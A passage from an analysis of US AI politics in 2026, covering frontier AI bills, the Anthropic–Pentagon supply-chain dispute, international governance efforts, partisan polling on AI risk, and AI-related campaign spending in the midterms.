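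In July the pair introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes it and several competing bills.

| Bill | Main sponsors | What it would do |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Obernolte (R), Trahan (D) | Require audits, safety assessments and incident reports; let the commerce secretary suspend a model in an emergency |
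| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Hawley (R), Richard Blumenthal (D) | Require developers to put advanced models through an Energy Department testing programme before deployment |
| AI Agent Accountability Act | Hawley (R), Chris Murphy (D) | Make developers and operators of AI agents liable for hacking |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Sanders (I), Greg Casar (D) | Ban superintelligence and pause advanced development until a new agency is ready |
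| AI Kill Switch Act | Ted Lieu (D) | Require companies to be able to shut down their systems; let the homeland security secretary order a shutdown after certain catastrophic incidents |

The FRONTIER Act would cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, the same threshold as SB 1047. Its emergency power would apply to development and internal use as well as release, which is more than most opponents of a slowdown would accept. But the commerce secretary would first have to find an "imminent catastrophic risk". Hardly anything that happened in 2026 would have met that test, and METR's doubts about Anthropic's methods suggest that a risk might grow without clear warning.

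The bill Hawley and Blumenthal introduced in September 2025 puts the burden on the company. A company could not deploy an advanced model without taking part in the testing, and would be fined at least $1 million a day if it did. This is much closer to how governments treat new medicines. Under the bill, a company could still train a dangerous model and use it internally unless officials also policed those stages.

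On 19 November Trahan proposed turning the FRONTIER Act's preemption clause into a "floor". Suppose federal law gave a company 15 days to report an incident, and California gave it three. Under ordinary preemption, the company would have 15 days everywhere. Under a floor, California's three-day limit would still apply, but the federal limit would replace another state's 30-day limit. Since a frontier company usually sells the same model nationwide, it might follow the strictest state's rules everywhere. Supporters of strong rules like a floor for that reason, and the industry dislikes it because the differences between states would remain.

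Trahan would also add audits of recursive self-improvement. Obernolte has not endorsed her changes, and she may go ahead without him. Her bill would then be more useful to people worried about catastrophe but could lose its main Republican sponsor.

Bills that have not passed will lapse when the new Congress meets in January, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Democrats will control both chambers, but with 56 senators and about 259 representatives they would need 11 Republican senators and 31 House Republicans to override a veto by Trump. Democrats also disagree about procedure, and some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against a special panel on AI because it would take work away from their committees. Lau and colleagues point to a new House caucus on AI safety and innovation, with two Democratic chairs and one Republican, as a sign of more cooperation.

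Dean Ball, who advised Trump's administration on AI policy, and Ben Buchanan, who advised Biden's, argued in May that the parties could already agree on a plan. They wrote in the Foundation for American Innovation's *This Is What Should Unite the Right and the Left on A.I* (2026) that AI's dangers to national security are immediate and that Washington lacks urgency. They want leaders of both parties to adopt a strategic blueprint before AI overwhelms "a distracted and sclerotic U.S. government". Treating the danger as a national security issue gives Republicans a reason to act without adopting Sanders's distrust of business. But if the government is as sclerotic as Ball and Buchanan think, passing a law will not be enough, because an agency would need people who understand frontier models well enough to use its powers, and Karpf's point about salaries applies to them too.

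### May a supplier limit what the government does?

The government is also one of Anthropic's customers, and in 2026 the two fought over who could limit the use of Claude. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California describes how the dispute began.

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's contracts with the Pentagon always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon didn't treat these prohibitions as a security risk at the time. It granted Anthropic a top secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million. In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its other restrictions but kept those two.

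Amodei argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law "was not written to address". A supplier is well placed to judge its product's reliability, just as an aircraft maker is well placed to limit how much a plane can carry. But the claim that the law is inadequate is a political judgement, and although Amodei may be right, he wasn't elected to make that decision.

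At a meeting on 24 February, Hegseth, the defence secretary, called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said other suppliers would never hold a veto over the department. He gave the company three days to accept. If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the limits. The judge later observed that the first threat implied Anthropic was a danger to national security and the second implied it was essential to it.

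Anthropic refused. On 27 February Trump called it a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" and told every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with it, even business unrelated to the military.

Two courts have since ruled differently under different laws. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in California found that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for criticising it. Anthropic had no technical means to disable Claude once the Pentagon had installed it, and she found no reason to believe the company would sabotage the model. She also wrote that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

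On 25 September an appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon. The law in that case covers any person who may "manipulate" a product, whereas the law in the California case requires an adversary, as the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains. The majority held that Anthropic manipulates Claude when it trains the model to refuse certain tasks. It had "no reason to doubt" the company's "noble intentions" but said the question was "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson wrote in dissent that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", as Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* reports.

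The majority's reading is so broad that the Pentagon could treat almost any AI company as a supply chain risk, since they all train their models to refuse some requests. For now, the Pentagon can remove Claude from its systems and stop contractors from using it in Pentagon work, though other agencies may still buy it. Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*).

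Trump turned the Pentagon's position into general policy in June. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) requires national security agencies to ensure that no company can disable, degrade or "prevent use of" an AI system that personnel depend on, or materially change it without the government's approval. Agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against this policy, though they can grant exceptions of up to a year. The memorandum also requires the government's use of AI to respect the Constitution and civil liberties.

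Ball praised the memorandum as a smart policy document. In *Three Labs With a Plan and A Memorandum*, Mowshowitz reads it as allowing the government any use, not only "all lawful use", because a company could not enforce its terms if the government ignored them. He also notes reports that the National Security Agency was using Anthropic's Mythos for offensive cyber operations at the time, which may explain the exceptions.

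The government has a strong case against remote control by suppliers, since soldiers in combat can't rely on a system that a company in San Francisco could switch off. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* extends this to contracts, arguing that a company cannot embed itself in military systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations". But Anthropic's terms were not much of a veto. The Pentagon knew about them before it signed, could buy from others, and had Amodei's offer to help it switch. A supplier should be able to refuse a sale or sell on stated terms, and the government should be able to reject those terms. Hegseth went well beyond that when he tried to cut Anthropic off from every defence contractor.

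Suppliers' limits also do little to protect the public when a competitor will sell without them. Anyone who shares Amodei's worry about surveillance needs Congress to pass a law restricting it, which would bind the Pentagon whichever model it used.

Lieu's bill would require companies to keep the ability to shut down their systems, while the memorandum directs agencies to make sure companies can't. Congress could reconcile the two by giving the government its own way to shut down military systems. Congress would then have to trust the military to notice a malfunction and stop a system it was relying on.

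The dispute should also worry people who want a regulator with the power to block models. Judge Lin found that officials had used national security as a pretext to punish a critic, and an official with the FRONTIER Act's emergency power might do the same. That risk makes it seem more reasonable to require the Commerce Department to persuade a court first, as Anthropic's leaked September bill would. If a court heard the case within days of an order, officials could act quickly but could not punish a company for long without evidence.

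### International bodies

No American authority can limit what a Chinese company does in China. In June, OpenAI joined Anthropic and Hassabis in calling for international coordination that would make it possible to slow frontier AI development.

The Trump administration is willing to negotiate with China directly but opposes a global regulator. In February its delegation to an AI summit in India advocated "the rejection of global governance" in favour of national sovereignty, according to the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026). MeriTalk notes that the summit's declaration emphasised "industry-led voluntary measures", whereas the first summit in the series, at Bletchley Park in Britain in 2023, focused heavily on safety. *The AI Prosperity Compact* (2026), a G20 statement from September, treated AI mainly as a source of productivity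 and industrial growth.

Britain hopes to change the G20's emphasis when it takes over the presidency in 2027. On 30 November Andy Burnham, the prime minister, called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. His proposed "Manchester Compact" would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses.

The G20 has the advantage of including both the United States and China, but it works by consensus and cannot fine a company or inspect a data centre. Burnham has also suggested that international principles should come before a British AI law, so he would be asking other countries to accept rules that Britain has not yet made binding at home. Incident disclosure is probably the easiest part to agree on, since the United States and China took steps in September towards a hotline for reporting incidents.

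## How far party predicts views on AI risk

Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan could write a bill together partly because their parties had not taken opposite sides on AI. If the parties take opposite sides, such bills will become much harder to pass, and federal policy could reverse with each new president, as it did in January 2025.

In a stable left–right split over AI risk, Democrats and Republicans would give pollsters very different answers, and the same party would be more worried on almost every question. This pattern would last for years, including after the White House changed parties.

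Presidential approval is an example of a question that Democrats and Republicans answer very differently. The AI Policy Institute, a non-profit that favours stronger AI rules, surveyed 1,007 likely voters on 10 and 11 June 2026 and found that 5% of Democrats and 81% of Republicans approved of Trump's performance (*AI Toplines*, 2026). In a group split equally between the two parties, the best guess without knowing anyone's party is that each person disapproves, which would be right 57% of the time. Guessing that Democrats disapprove and Republicans approve would be right 88% of the time.

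In the same poll, 87% of Democrats and 82% of Republicans agreed that there is a serious risk of losing control of AI and that Congress should address it. The best guess for a voter in either party is "agrees," so knowing a person's party doesn't improve the guess. The statement was leading, because it asserted the risk and asked two things at once, so the poll probably overstates how many voters worry. But voters in both parties responded to the same statement.

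Small gaps may also be chance. AIPI gives a margin of error of 4.2 points for the whole sample. About 350 respondents belonged to each party, and the margin for a group of that size is

4.2 × √(1,007 ÷ 350) ≈ 7.1 points.

For the difference between two such groups, it is

√(7.1² + 7.1²) ≈ 10 points.

The margin is somewhat smaller when nearly everyone gives the same answer, but the five-point gap on loss of control could still be noise.

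### State legislators before ChatGPT

In December 2021, nearly a year before ChatGPT appeared, the political scientists Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff emailed a survey to 7,355 state legislators. Their paper, *How New Issues Become Polarized*, reports the answers from 129 legislative offices in 44 states.

The parties agreed more about the need to regulate AI than about how to do it. About two-thirds of the legislators thought it better to start regulating AI at once than to wait, with no significant party difference. Asked whether AI's social and ethical risks were a major concern or easy to deal with, 76% of Democrats and 70% of Republicans chose "major concern". But 67% of Democrats wanted formal government regulation, compared with 38% of Republicans. The parties also disagreed about some uses of AI. For example, 51% of Democrats and 18% of Republicans thought the risks of police use outweighed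 the benefits.

Fewer than 2% of the legislators replied, including about 43 Democrats and 84 Republicans. With groups that small, a gap of up to about 18 points could be due to chance. The survey is therefore fairly good evidence of the large disagreements but weak evidence of agreement.

Jacobson and colleagues also followed four cases in which states regulated AI, one of which involved two votes.

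| State | What the measure did | How the parties voted |
|---|---|---|
| Idaho, 2019 | Opened algorithms that assess defendants before trial to public inspection | Unanimous support |
| Illinois, 2019 | Made employers tell applicants that AI would review their interview videos, and get their consent | Support from both parties |
| Illinois, 2021 | Made some employers that use AI in hiring report applicants' race | Some Republicans opposed |
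| Colorado, 2021 | Made insurers test their pricing systems for discrimination | Party line |
| Colorado, 2022 | Paused purchases of facial recognition by police and schools | Democrats and some Republicans in favour |

From these cases they draw four "partisan triggers", which can make legislators treat a new issue as a party matter.

- **How people define the problem.** Supporters of the Idaho bill first said it would prevent racial bias, which an opponent denied was happening. The sponsor then stressed that nobody could see inside the "black box". Legislators removed a requirement to show that the algorithms were free of bias, and the bill passed unanimously.
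- **The policy tool.** Illinois Republicans accepted a duty to inform applicants, but some opposed a duty to report data to the state.
- **Who takes part.** Colorado's insurance bill set insurers against civil rights and consumer groups, and no academics testified. Six academics supported the facial recognition bill the next year, and only two witnesses opposed it.
- **The policy area.** Policing usually divides the parties, but the facial recognition bill also covered schools, which made it less of a fight about crime.

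Campaigners can try to place a new issue in the policy area where the politics most favor them. Jacobson and colleagues call this "subsystem shopping". Dean Ball and Ben Buchanan do something similar when they present AI as a national security problem, and so do legislators who present it as a child protection issue.

None of these laws concerned catastrophic risk. The first trigger is encouraging for people who worry about that risk, because loss of control is a new problem that neither party is identified with. The third is less encouraging, because Trump's allies have spent months telling Republicans that the people who warn about catastrophic risk are left-wing effective altruists.

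The second trigger is probably the most important for Congress. Jacobson and colleagues warn of a "pseudo-consensus", in which Democrats accept a weak rule as a first step and Republicans accept it to avoid a stronger one. Both parties have sponsored state bills that make frontier companies disclose their safety practices, but legislators who agreed on disclosure may not agree on a regulator that can block a model, which is a much stronger tool. The Senate's 99–1 vote against a moratorium on state AI laws didn't settle that question either.

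The study covers only measures that became law, so it misses any that a party fight killed.

### What members of Congress have said

*What Washington Says About AGI* describes an attempt to find out where every member of Congress stands on AI. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. Claude Sonnet 4.5 searched the web for each member's public statements. Another model, GPT-4o, scored the statements from 0 to 100 on how seriously the member took AGI, how much they worried about a threat to humanity and how much they focused on China.

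A model may be unsure which score to give, so the analysis averages the possibilities. If GPT-4o gave a 60% probability to a score of 90 and a 40% probability to 30, the member's score would be

0.6 × 90 + 0.4 × 30 = 66.

The analysis compared the scores with each member's place on a left–right scale from the website GovTrack. Attention to AGI showed no clear party pattern. The scores for worry about humanity looked mostly like noise, but most of the members with the highest scores were Democrats. The most conservative members were more likely to talk about AI only as a race with China.

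The list of members who take AGI seriously shows the difference between the parties better than the scores do. Of the 21 members listed, 11 caucus with the Democrats and ten are Republicans, but the two groups tend to draw different conclusions about powerful AI. According to the analysis, ten of the 11 have at least some concern about safety, compared with only four of the ten Republicans, even counting a "maybe" for Dan Crenshaw of Texas. Nearly all the others worry about losing to China.

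These numbers are small enough that a few unusual people affect them. Three of the Democrats have technical backgrounds. Bill Foster of Illinois used neural networks as a physicist in the 1990s, Ted Lieu of California has a computer science degree, and Don Beyer of Virginia enrolled in a master's programme in machine learning in his seventies. Their training may explain their concern better than their party does.

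The method has larger problems. Claude found no substantial quotations from 151 members, more than a quarter of Congress, so the analysis can't show what they think. The scores were spot-checked, but nobody measured how often they were wrong. A reader who works in politics pointed out that members can express concern about a problem and then vote against every bill that addresses it. The results are best treated as a rough guide to what members had said before the incidents of summer 2026.

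### What voters fear

A Pew Research Center survey in June 2025 found almost no party gap in general concern about AI. Half of Republicans and 51% of Democrats were more concerned than excited about its growing use in daily life.

Pollsters asked about graver dangers in several surveys in September and October 2026. Public First questioned 2,064 adults for Politico on 13–15 September, just after Amodei's first essay, and The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) breaks down the results by 2024 vote. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports a poll from the following weekend. In October, Ipsos asked Americans for ABC News and *The Washington Post* whether AI posed a "high risk" of various harms, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*.

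| View, in 2026 | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| There is a serious risk of losing control, and Congress should address it (AIPI, June) | 87% | 82% | 5 |
| AI poses at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity (The Blaze, September, by 2024 vote) | 72% | 61% | 11 |
| AI poses a high risk of human extinction (The Pulse of NH, October) | 40% | 24% | 16 |
| AI's risks are very serious (YouGov, September) | 53% | 29% | 24 |
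| AI poses a high risk of increasing economic inequality (The Pulse of NH, October) | 66% | 36% | 30 |

Democrats are more worried on every line, which is some evidence of a consistent pattern. They seem to differ from Republicans mainly in how strongly they worry. One odd exception is that 17% of each side chose the answer in Politico's poll that AI will "almost certainly" destroy humanity.

Party is still a poor predictor of what an individual thinks about extinction. Most Democrats and most Republicans do not call it a high risk, so the best guess is the same for both. Knowing someone's party would raise the share of correct guesses from 59% to 62% on whether the risks are "very serious", and from 51% to 65% on inequality. The larger gain on inequality fits what Jacobson and colleagues found in Colorado and Illinois, because inequality divided the parties long before AI did.

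Views about jobs may predict other views on AI better than party does. On 16–18 September, YouGov interviewed 2,051 adults for CBS News and found that people who expected AI to take jobs were more pessimistic about it in other ways. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) says that views "don't closely follow age or partisanship". That is hard to reconcile with the 24-point party gap YouGov found days later, unless the two polls mostly asked about different things. But worry about jobs also differs by party. In June, 61% of Democrats and 47% of Republicans worried that AI could put someone in their household out of work, according to a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 4,531 adults reported in The Star's *Half of Americans fear AI could put someone in their household out* (2026).

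### What voters want done

Most voters in both parties want more regulation of AI, though support is higher among Democrats. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that ended on 5 October, 80% of Democrats and 61% of Republicans supported stricter rules, according to CNA's *Most US voters say Trump, Congress don't take AI risks seriously*. The poll covered 4,506 adults, including 3,526 registered voters, so the 19-point gap is unlikely to be due to sampling error alone.

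Trump voters were more divided than Harris voters about pausing AI development. In Politico's poll, 58% of Kamala Harris voters wanted a pause and 28% wanted development to continue, while Trump voters split 44% to 40%. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough to prevent* reports a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults that ended on 20 September, in which 55% said slowing down would be good and 13% said it would be bad, but it gives no figures by party.

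The alternatives a poll question offers can affect answers much more than party does. AIPI asked about a temporary ban on building more powerful AI until research showed that such systems were safe.

| AIPI's choice | Chose the ban, all voters | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| A ban or no regulation | 63% | 73% | 56% |
| A ban or required safety measures | 21% | 26% | 18% |

Depending on the alternative offered, either most Republicans or fewer than one in five would choose a ban. Changing the alternative moved the total share choosing a ban by 42 points, compared with party gaps of 17 and eight points.

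The clearest policy disagreement is over whether the United States should coordinate AI regulation with other countries or act independently. When Fox News (2026) asked voters in May, six in ten Democrats chose coordination and six in ten Republicans chose independence. Knowing a voter's party would therefore raise the share of correct guesses about their answer from 50% to 60%, a larger gain than on most questions about AI's dangers. This division matters for Sanders and Amodei, who both need an agreement with China.

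Republicans sometimes favored AI regulation more than Democrats did. In March, Napolitan News Service (2026) asked 1,000 registered voters whether light or strict regulation was the bigger risk, and mentioned that strict rules might let China lead. Light regulation was the bigger risk for 48% of Republicans and 42% of Democrats. The difference is small enough to be chance, but if Democrats consistently favored regulation more, a much larger share of them than of Republicans would have chosen light regulation as the bigger risk.

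Evidence from outside the United States also suggests that regulating AI need not be a left-wing cause. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) report an experiment on 14,239 people in seven countries, 2,012 of them American. In December 2025, they asked people to choose between pairs of invented proposals that varied in whether they put safety or innovation first, gave authority to governments or companies, and worked nationally or internationally. People chose proposals that put safety first 12 percentage points more often than those that put innovation first. Left-wing and right-wing people had similar preferences, while those who saw AI as risky cared more about safety. But the comparison by ideology pooled all seven countries, so it could hide a division among Americans.

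### How much voters care, and whom they trust

Many voters who want AI regulated care more about other issues. In Stagwell's *September Harvard Caps / Harris Poll* (2026), 74% favoured a bipartisan agency to regulate AI, but 45% named inflation as their top personal concern. Politicians can safely ignore a popular proposal if hardly anyone bases their vote on it. AI may come to influence more votes, since 75% of Democrats and 69% of Republicans told AIPI that it would become a more important political issue.

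Neither party had won voters' trust on AI. An NBC News poll of 1,000 registered voters, taken from 27 February to 3 March, asked which party handled AI better. Republicans got 20%, Democrats 19%, "neither" 33% and "about the same" 24%, according to Ranked Brief's *America Uses AI But Doesn't Trust It*. When a Fox News (2026) poll in April asked which party would do better, 51% chose the Democrats and 46% the Republicans. The two polls are consistent, because most voters pick their own party when pressed, but more than half avoid choosing when given another option.

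By September, 67% of adults disapproved of Trump's handling of AI, according to a poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago. But this hadn't clearly helped the Democrats, as few people thought either party had an advantage on the issue, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026).

Republicans and Democrats have begun to differ in how much they trust AI companies. In 2024, OpenAI's reputation score was one point higher among Republicans than among Democrats. Axios (2026) reports that the gap had grown to 12 points by May 2026, and that gaps had also widened for Nvidia and Meta. If Democrats come to distrust AI companies more than Republicans do, they will have a reason to want stricter rules even if both parties are equally afraid of losing control of AI.

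### Before and after September 2026

The warnings in September did not obviously make more Americans fear a catastrophe. In the October Reuters/Ipsos poll, 62% of voters said AI could get out of control and threaten humanity's future, about the same share as in August 2025. The share of adults who thought AI was having a negative effect on society rose from 36% in August to 39% in September, a change within the margin of error.

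The party gap may have grown even though the totals hardly moved. In July, YouGov found that 63% of Americans thought AI was advancing too quickly, including 68% of Democrats and 56% of Republicans. In September, 64% told AP-NORC that it was developing too fast, including about three-quarters of Democrats and about half of Republicans. At face value, the gap roughly doubled, from 12 points to about 25. But the polls came from different organisations and used different wording, so this one comparison isn't enough to show that anything changed in September.

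Starting in 2021, while Joe Biden was president, Pew regularly found Republicans more concerned about AI than Democrats. In 2023, 59% of Republicans were more concerned than excited about it. Their concern then fell while Democrats' rose, until the two parties were level in June 2025. By autumn 2026, Democrats were clearly more worried in most polls.

That reversal is the best evidence against a long-standing ideological divide. One explanation is that people worry more about AI when they distrust the president in charge of it. If so, a Democratic president could reverse the gap again. Another explanation is that the parties are only now working out where they stand, and that the present gap will last. Polls taken under a single president can't distinguish between these explanations.

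### Three forecasts

The economist Arnold Kling expects AI to become part of the existing party conflict. In Kling's view, AI matters mainly to college-educated Democrats, who will add it to the causes they already support. He thinks they feel threatened because AI could make their degrees less valuable, and he predicts that the audience at the 2028 Democratic convention will boo anyone who speaks in favour of AI.

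In *AIPolitics 19*, the political scientist Kyle Saunders agrees with Kling about absorption, at least for ordinary voters so far. He cites spring polling in which about 20% of Democrats viewed AI favourably and 56% unfavourably, while Republicans were evenly divided. But he notes that older Democrats dislike AI most, and that younger, more educated ones are slightly more favourable. This counts against Kling's explanation, since younger graduates probably have the most to lose if their degrees lose value.

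The polls fit fairly well with the idea that AI is being absorbed into existing party disputes. Party predicts answers best when a question about AI touches an issue that already divided the parties, such as inequality or cooperation with foreign governments.

Alternatively, AI could divide both parties for a long time. Saunders (2026), in *AIPolitics 18*, draws a map with one line between Democrats and Republicans and a second, at right angles to it, between supporters and opponents of AI. Sanders and Reid Hoffman, a technology investor and Democratic donor, are on the same side of the first line and opposite sides of the second. Saunders applies the map to politicians, donors and policy specialists, and does not claim that voters divide this way.

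He suggests two ways the division could spread to voters. Unemployment could rise by about two percentage points and be blamed on AI, an idea he takes from the political scientist Andy Hall. Or anger about data centres could spread, as in Festus, Missouri, where voters removed half the city council over one. He says he would be wrong if either happened and voters still hadn't divided over AI within an election or two, which would mean the split was only ever a dispute among donors.

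Political scientists disagree about how such divisions reach voters. Edward Carmines and James Stimson argued in 1989 that party leaders took clear positions on race after 1964 and voters followed. Saunders and Alan Abramowitz think the divisions came more from voters moving to the party that matched their views, once leaders had made the parties' positions clear. If Carmines and Stimson are right, Trump could strongly influence what Republicans think about AI. If Saunders and Abramowitz are right, Republicans who already distrust AI may look for leaders who agree with them.

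Voters in AIPI's June poll may have been responding to who was in charge, Democrats most of all. About 65% of Republicans supported safety reviews of advanced models however AIPI described them. Among Democrats, 76% preferred a formal review to light-touch oversight, but only 56% supported the testing that the federal government, under Trump, was already doing with AI companies. The questions also differed in other ways, so this is far from proof.

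Third, both parties may compete for the popular position. Political scientists call something a valence issue when nearly everyone wants the same result and politicians argue about who can deliver it. Keeping AI under human control looks like one. In an AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten adults, including most people in both parties, said it was very or extremely important for the government to ensure this. Bill McInturff, a Republican pollster, called AI "up for grabs". Trump's move from "hoax" in September to "I don't mind guardrails" in November fits this account, though he may have had other reasons.

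Both parties could support human control of AI and still disagree about how to secure it. Republicans could promise it through a White House accord and Democrats through a regulator. Voters would then hear both parties support control while Congress divided over the law.

### Do partisan allies help?

People who campaign for AI safety disagree about whether to welcome partisan help. Many fear that if one party adopts their cause, the other will reject it. For this reason, *What Washington Says About AGI* calls it "troubling" that most of the members of Congress who worry most are Democrats.

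In *AI safety has been getting polarization wrong*, the blogger garrison (2026) replies that adopting a popular cause makes a politician look better without making the cause look worse. His main examples are Trump's retreats on tariffs and on the "Minneapolis occupation", which both followed fierce partisan criticism of unpopular policies. He adds that when Sanders opposed Flock's surveillance cameras, many people on the right said they disliked Sanders but agreed with him. On this view, campaigners should support groups on both sides that have large audiences, because changing Trump's mind will take heavy public pressure.

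Those examples show that partisan criticism can work, but garrison chose cases where it did. Climate change is a counterexample. Republican and Democratic voters gave fairly similar answers about it in the 1990s, but it is now one of the issues they differ on most. People also notice the price increases from tariffs within months, while a frontier pause would protect them from something that hasn't happened.

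The argument is also stronger for some policies than for others. Large majorities in both parties support required safety measures, so a Republican who opposed them just because Sanders liked them would be taking an unpopular position. Support for a ban is much less firm, because most people who backed one preferred required safety measures when AIPI offered that option.

In garrison's view, groups rarely turn down donors for also funding the other side, unless the donor is a famous partisan such as George Soros or Charles Koch. Trump's allies have been trying to give effective altruism's donors the same reputation. If they succeed, a conservative safety group that takes these donors' money could lose more credibility with Republicans than it gains by spending it.

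## Campaign money and the 2026 midterm elections

The AI industry and its critics both spent heavily on the 2026 elections, and the two largest networks supported candidates from both parties. They worked mainly through super PACs, political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums but may not give to candidates. On 3 November the Democrats won both chambers of Congress, and voters in dozens of towns restricted data centres. Brad Carson, who co-founded the network that favours regulation, called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts", according to NDTV Profit. The election showed that the industry is unpopular, but it is much weaker evidence that AI money or fear of a catastrophe decided many races.

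### The networks and their donors

Leading the Future is the AI industry's main network. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, gave another $25 million, according to *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026). Its strategists copied the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, Fairshake, which rewards friendly candidates in both parties and punishes unfriendly ones. The network has one arm for Democrats, Think Big, and one for Republicans, American Mission. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) also describes a non-profit arm, Build American AI, which can run issue advertisements without naming its donors.

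Leading the Future (2025) says it supports candidates who want a "smart, clear, and consistent national regulatory framework", which in practice means a federal law that preempts state laws. Such a law could be strict, but the network's donors mostly favour light regulation.

Carson, a former Democratic congressman, founded the rival network, Public First, with Chris Stewart, a former Republican congressman (Gold, 2025, *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads*). By September its non-profit, Public First Action, had raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic, according to Scripps News (2026). Dario Amodei and some Anthropic researchers also gave to the network's super PACs, Jobs and Democracy, which supports Democrats, and Defending Our Values, which supports Republicans. The network wants binding rules for frontier companies and thinks both parties have to support them. In July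 it announced a $15 million project to win over conservatives (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *AI watchdog Public First Action launches $15 million conservative AI project*). Some of its donors are anonymous, although it wants AI companies to disclose more.

OpenAI's leaders were on both sides of this contest. In September, Sam Altman endorsed Amodei's call for pacing, after Brockman had helped pay for a campaign against the congressional candidate who wrote New York's frontier AI law. OpenAI says it is independent of Leading the Future, although its global policy chief reportedly helped conceive the group (Los Angeles Times, 2026). A donor who wanted strong federal rules had little reason to oppose a candidate with experience of writing AI law. This weakens a defense Altman and Brockman might offer, that they want federal rules and object only to a patchwork of state ones. In November, however, Brockman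 joined Altman in calling for limits on superintelligence.

Two smaller groups concentrated on defeating candidates. Guardrails Alliance, which started in June, gets money from AI industry employees and from unions of teachers and professors. It wants to make the industry's donations so unpopular that politicians refuse them. Rob Flaherty, who worked on Kamala Harris's 2024 campaign, runs the other group, Tomorrow Together, with Karthik Ganapathy. Gage calls both groups populist because they object much more to who controls AI than to the technology.

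Sources disagree about a fifth group, the Alliance for a Better Future. Gage describes it as a "pro-AI" ally of Leading the Future, but the group's own statements contradict this. Its *Pro-Innovation, Pro-Family Organization Launches To Fight for AI Safeguards* (2026) accuses technology companies of seeking "regulatory and legal amnesty". In *Fighting for a Better Future*, Littlejohn, the chairman of its policy council, traces it to a group of conservatives who fought the 2025 moratorium on state AI laws. Their slogan, "no preemption without protection", means that Congress should override the states only if it passes robust safeguards of its own. Axios' *New conservative group launches push for tougher AI rules* (2026) matches the group's account. Gage's description may come from the group calling itself "pro-innovation". The group is mostly concerned with children, work and American control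 of AI, and says little about extinction.

### Why the spending totals differ

Published totals for AI money in the 2026 midterms range from $37 million to more than $200 million. The totals differ in whether they count money raised or money spent, which groups they cover, and their cutoff dates.

*AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (Axios, 2026) and *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (Office of Rep. Lieu, 2026), which reproduces a CNBC article, give fundraising totals from the networks. *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (Michigan Public, 2026) relies on OpenSecrets, a non-profit that tracks campaign spending. *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Gage and Rogelberg, 2026) uses a tracker from the newsletter Transformer, and *AI super PACs flood money into state elections* (Jenkins, 2026) uses one by the technology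 writer Molly White.

| Amount | What it covers | Up to | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| $140 million raised | Leading the Future and its affiliates, by their own account | April | Axios |
| More than $200 million raised | The two largest networks, by their own account | End of June | Office of Rep. Lieu |
| $37 million spent | The two largest networks | Mid-June | Los Angeles Times |
| $43.3 million spent | AI-focused super PACs, congressional races | Late June | Michigan Public |
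| More than $50 million spent | AI-related super PACs on both sides | Late June | Rogelberg |
| $55.5 million spent | AI-focused PACs, federal races | Mid-August | Jenkins |
| $50.7 million spent | The two largest networks, primaries only | Late October | HR NEWS |
| $72.3 million spent | AI-focused super PACs, as reported to the Federal Election Commission | 6 November | Gage |
| $63 million spent | Public First, by its own account | After the election | NDTV Profit |
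| At least $54 million spent | Leading the Future | After the election | NDTV Profit |

The last two figures add up to $117 million, about $45 million more than the tracker's total for all AI-focused super PACs. The tracker counts only independent expenditures, which pay for campaigning for or against a federal candidate without that candidate's involvement. It therefore leaves out issue advertising, presumably staff and polling, and state races such as the one for governor of Florida, where Leading the Future spent over $2 million. Public First also gave $3 million to a committee supporting Scott Wiener in California, according to UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham*, and both groups could count that money as spending.

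Fundraising totals are even less comparable. Leading the Future said it raised $125 million in the second half of 2025, but its main committee reported receiving $50.3 million. The larger number covers the whole network and may include pledges. That would explain why White's tracker lists only $107 million raised by all AI-focused PACs by mid-August.

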